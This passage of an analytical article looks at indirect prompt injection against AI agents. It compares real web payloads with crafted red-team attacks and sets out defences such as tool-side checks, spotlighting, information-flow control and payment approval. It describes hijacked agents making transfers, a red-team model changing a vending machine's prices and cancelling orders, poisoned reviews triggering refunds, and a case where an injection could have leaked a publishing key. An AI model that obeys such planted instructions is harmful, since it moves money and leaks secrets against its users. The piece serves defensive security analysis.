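Small open models followed real web payloads in 4.2% of runs, but researchers' test attacks hijacked open models in at least 82% of the banking scenarios. The main reason is probably that the researchers know what system they are attacking. For example, they can put a transfer request in a transaction note because they know the agent can make transfers. Site owners rarely know that much about the AI systems that visit their sites.

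Test attackers also get feedback and keep what works. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and both sides improved by playing against each other. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also manipulated a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders.

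Gray Swan gets its attacks from public contests with prizes. In the contest that ended on 27 November 2026, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants successfully attacked any model. A benchmark built from the winning entries leaves out everyone else's failures. By contrast, most payloads in a random sample from the web were written by people who never checked whether their text worked.

Web payloads are also easy to recognise. For example, a request for random numbers has nothing to do with the page around it. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter says skilled attackers, by contrast, now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions.

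Zscaler's 15% falls between the two extremes, as one might expect, because Zscaler tested a real payload on the kind of agent it was written for, one that could make payments. The security company PromptArmor tries something similar on a larger scale in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that turns attacks the company has observed into tests based on office work.

A rate from web payloads is a better guide than one from crafted attacks to what happens when an agent reads ordinary pages today. Crafted attacks are more useful for judging what a determined person could do with an email or a product review.

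### Do indirect attacks need fewer tries?

Lakera observed that indirect attacks succeeded after fewer attempts than direct ones. At the rates OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker would also need fewer indirect attempts, about 27 for each success compared with 2,000 direct ones.

But the two tests used different attacks. GPT-Red wrote the direct ones, and OpenAI uses GPT-Red's results to train its models, so part of the difference may come from that training. A fair comparison would put the same instruction in a chat message and in a retrieved document, with the same tools available, and count how often the model follows each.

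Results for indirect injection also vary with the route the attack takes. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 for robustness against attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.910 against attacks through function calls.

I think the claim is probably right for current closed models, because the gap in OpenAI's results is large and developers have had longer to practise defending against chat attacks. But indirect attacks may not take less effort overall, because attackers can retry much more easily in a chat box.

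But one planted text can reach the model many times. The next table combines the shop's invented traffic from the previous section with OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Chat messages | One poisoned review |
|---|---|---|
| Injections the model reads in a day | 200 | 3,000 |
| Share it follows | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| Bad refund calls in a day | 0.1 | 113 |

People submitted 201 injections, 200 through chat and one in a review, and the review caused nearly all the harm. A real review would rarely succeed at the average rate, since a given text tends to work either often or hardly at all. The result also depends on the shop retrieving the review very often. But even if the review worked on only one reading in a thousand, it would cause three bad refunds a day, thirty times as many as all the chat messages combined.

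### How permissions change the outcome

The shop can prevent most of those refunds without improving the model. Its refund tool could check the delivery records itself and refuse to refund any order that arrived on time. If 2% of orders are late, about two of the 113 calls would go through, and those customers had a good claim to a refund anyway.

This check works for chat too. A customer can trick the model into treating a refund as approved by a manager, but can't change the carrier's records through chat. Separating trusted from untrusted text helps much less in chat, because attacks arrive in the same customer messages that the agent has to handle.

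Separating reviews and other retrieved documents from instructions can help a lot, depending on how the shop does it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes two approaches from Microsoft. One, called spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, but the model can still ignore the marks. Zhu and colleagues tested spotlighting as one of six defences.

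Microsoft's other approach, FIDES, uses information-flow control. Software tracks which data came from an untrusted source and what that data has influenced, so it can block a sensitive tool call even if the model tries to make one. The shop could let its assistant quote reviews but refuse any refund call that a review had influenced. But some agents have to act on what outsiders write. An agent that processes refund requests would be useless if it could never issue a refund after reading one.

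On the open web, a spending limit caps the loss from each payment but does little against a scam that relies on many small ones, since a $3 licence fee would fit under almost any limit. Asking the user to approve every payment would help more, but a developer might still approve a $3 licence because the scammers designed the same page to fool people. The approval request should at least show who receives the money and which website the charge came from.

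What enforces the approval step also matters. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI suggests prompts telling the model to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. That is a sensible way to prevent the model's own mistakes, but an injection that takes over the model could also make it skip the check. Payment software that requires a click from the user doesn't rely on the model to enforce approval.

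Approval steps can miss attacks by email, because a leak like EchoLeak involves no tool call to refuse. An assistant that reads strangers' emails alongside private files therefore needs limits on the external content its answers can load. Preventing it from searching both at once would be safer still, but would make it less useful to employees.

Permissions matter most in code repositories, where an agent may be able to run commands. At Cline, if the agent obeyed one injected instruction, an attacker could go on to steal a publishing key. At ambient-code, Claude had far narrower permissions, and the worst result would probably have been a misleading comment.
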